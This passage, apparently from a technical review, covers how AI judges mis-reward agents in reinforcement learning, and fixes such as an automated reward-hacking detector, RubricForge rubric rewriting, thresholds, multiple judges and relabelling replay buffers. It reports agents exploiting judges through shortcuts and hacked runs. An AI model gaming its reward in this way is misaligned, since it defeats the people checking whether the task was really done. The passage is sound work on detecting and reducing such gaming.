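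The researchers then gave a language-model agent that could run programs the training logs, which contained the prompts, answers and total scores, but not the components of those scores. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred at various steps and then searched more closely around the steps where it became more common. It flagged all six hacked runs and estimated when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average, at a cost of about 5 cents per run. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed three of the six, and showing it the scores did not help.

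All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The detector also had complete logs, including late answers in which the shortcut was obvious, while a designer would have only the early part during training. The intermediate steps matter because, in an exploratory test, another model compared the first and last answers and dated the start of the hacking to step 631, although it had begun at about step 116.

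The search procedure should also work for an agent like Alice. A program could count how often her accepted negotiations contain repeated demands or end without a deal, then look for a sudden rise. Shortcuts in robot videos would be harder to count because someone would first have to describe the movements in words.

### Rewriting the rubric of a frozen judge

A designer who finds false acceptances can change the judge's instructions without changing its weights. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* automates this with a method called RubricForge. The main test used language-model agents that handled customer requests for a shop and an airline. A program determined the true outcome from the final state of the database. One frozen 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge.

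The method starts with a general, hand-written rubric:

1. The judge applies the rubric to a few labelled episodes.
2. A language model reads the misjudged episodes with their correct labels and rewrites the rubric, using only evidence visible in the episodes.
3. After many rounds, the program keeps the rubric that agrees best with the labels on a separate validation set.

The researchers used 85 labelled episodes to rewrite the rubric, 26 to choose among rubrics and 62 for the final test. The search took 208 judging calls, plus the rewriting calls. The final rubric has five criteria, one of which requires the agent to fulfil the request and get the user's confirmation.

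The table compares this result with two other changes to a prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rubric, customer service | 17.3% → 11.5% | 20% → 20% | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Four labelled examples added, customer service | 17.3% → 32.7% | 20% → 30% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| Optimised instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues' can task | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% | 0.74 → 0.69 |

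The rewritten rubric reduced false passes by one third, from 9 to 6 of 52 failures, although the paper describes the reduction as roughly half. A difference of three episodes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The judge still rejected 8 of the 10 successes, and an agent would learn very slowly from a reward with a $J$ of 0.08. Agreement with the labels rose by 11.5 percentage points on the episodes used to choose the rubric but by only 4.8 points on the test episodes, so a revised judge needs testing on new data.

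The overall rate also did not show that the judge accepted failures much more often for the airline than for the shop. With the original rubric, it accepted 7 of 16 airline failures and 2 of 36 shop failures. The new rubric reduced the airline figure to 4 and left the shop figure unchanged.

In a second task, online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47. The judge ranked outcomes slightly better, but the average error of its scores rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The larger error would matter if an agent trained on the scores themselves.

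The researchers did not train an agent with the new rubric, so the study shows only how the verdicts changed. Gumbsch and colleagues trained robots with their optimised instructions, and the success rate in simulation rose by up to 40 per cent. Repeating the search produced different instructions with similar results.

Their search scores each instruction by adding the share of failures it rejects to one hundredth of the share of successes it accepts. An instruction that rejects everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely moves on to a better one. The researchers ran ten searches per task and kept the best result. Some of the instructions also matched the judge's perceptual errors, such as calling a blue stick red, and might stop working if the lighting or camera changed.

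### Other remedies

The easiest way to reduce false positives is to set a stricter threshold. In *VLAW*, a fine-tuned judge that answered "yes" or "no" accepted 8 of 18 failures and 15 of 22 successes. The researchers then counted an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and they report far fewer false positives. With so few failures in the sample, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15 per cent even if the judge rejected all 18.

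*MARVL* (2026) sets the threshold $\theta$ from the judge's scores in the first 10,000 steps of training and converts each score $s$ into

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(s-\theta)}},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how sharply the reward rises around the threshold. This keeps the agent from accumulating small rewards for irrelevant actions, a problem that BiMI's threshold also addresses. But the first 10,000 steps contain only the behaviour of an agent at the start of training, so the threshold may not stop high scores for a failure that appears later.

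A threshold also cannot remove confident mistakes. In the customer-service study, the three failures that RubricForge caught scored 0.85 to 0.90 under the general rubric, so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted them. A very strict threshold can create blind spots, as it did in Yue and Vance's experiments.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and the agent earns a reward only when both accept. If their errors are independent, the FPR falls to 0.0025 and the TPR to 0.81. If they make the same mistakes, neither rate changes, but the number of judge calls doubles. Yue and Vance's five-judge majority vote failed, which suggests that designers should measure how often judges wrongly accept the same episodes before relying on their agreement.

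Adding examples to the prompt has less predictable effects. In the customer-service study, four labelled episodes almost doubled the false passes, from 9 to 17, because the judge became more likely to pass fluent failures. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, reduced false positives by adding videos of typical failures. The difference may be due to the choice of examples or to the use of explanations, which had a large effect in Kwon and colleagues' prompts. A designer should repeat the audit after adding examples to check whether they helped.

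Letting the judge abstain prevents some wrong rewards, but the agent does not learn from skipped episodes to avoid doubtful behaviour. A person could label those episodes instead, but if the judge abstains on 5 per cent of a million episodes, the person would have to label 50,000. Like a threshold, abstention also misses errors the judge makes with high confidence.

A programmed reward can correct errors that the designer knows about. In the three-behaviour example, the rare failure earns 0.98 and the intended behaviour earns 0.90. If a program detects one in ten of the rare failures at random and subtracts 1 each time, the rare failure earns 0.88 on average, and the intended behaviour becomes the better choice. But if the program always detects the same version of the failure, the agent can switch to another version and still earn 0.98. The highway and *LAPP* experiments also show that the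 programmed part can strongly affect what the agent learns, so designers should test each part of the reward separately.

Early stopping limits the damage from reward hacking but does not improve the judge. It is hard to predict when to stop, since hacking began at step 68 in one of Wang and colleagues' runs and at step 478 in another. Designers can save the policy at every audit and return to the one with the highest audited success rate. This would not have helped in Gumbsch and colleagues' nut-and-peg task, because agents trained with the original instruction never completed it.

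### Changing the prompt during training

Several of these remedies change the prompt and therefore the reward function, so a lower average reward afterwards does not necessarily mean that the agent has got worse. The designer can measure the effect of the new prompt by scoring the same stored episodes with both prompts. Any difference in reward then comes from the change of prompt or from chance variation in the judge's answers.

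The learning algorithm determines what happens to past experience when the judge's prompt changes. REINFORCE uses each negotiation once, so only the running average $\mu$ needs correcting. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 after 1,000 negotiations, and the new judge accepts 30 per cent. The first credits after the change average −0.2, and after another 1,000 negotiations $\mu$ is still 0.4. The outdated average does not change the expected direction of learning much, but it makes the updates noisier. Restarting the average when the prompt changes avoids the extra noise.

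Algorithms such as DQN learn from past steps stored in a replay buffer, each with the reward it earned at the time. Suppose a new judge rejects an exploit that the old one accepted. If 90 per cent of the stored examples of the exploit still have a reward of 1, the network will estimate its value at about 0.9, and the agent will continue to use it.

Deleting the buffer removes the outdated rewards, but it also discards accurate records of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Relabelling keeps these records and replaces only the rewards. The program must have stored the text or images the judge needs, because the numbers the agent observes may not be enough. Relabelling also requires a new call to the judge for every stored episode. At the text-davinci-002 price used earlier, relabelling 100,000 episodes would cost about $1,600.

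Any other component built from the old verdicts also needs updating. A saved table of verdicts needs to be rebuilt, and a scoring network needs to be retrained on new labels. Even after relabelling, DQN's value estimates take time to adjust, so a drop in performance just after the change does not prove that the new prompt is worse.

Human labels remain valid as long as the objective stays the same. One algorithm that Gumbsch and colleagues used draws half of each training batch from demonstrations and half from the agent's own experience. If people labelled the demonstrations, only the agent's half needs new rewards when the prompt changes.
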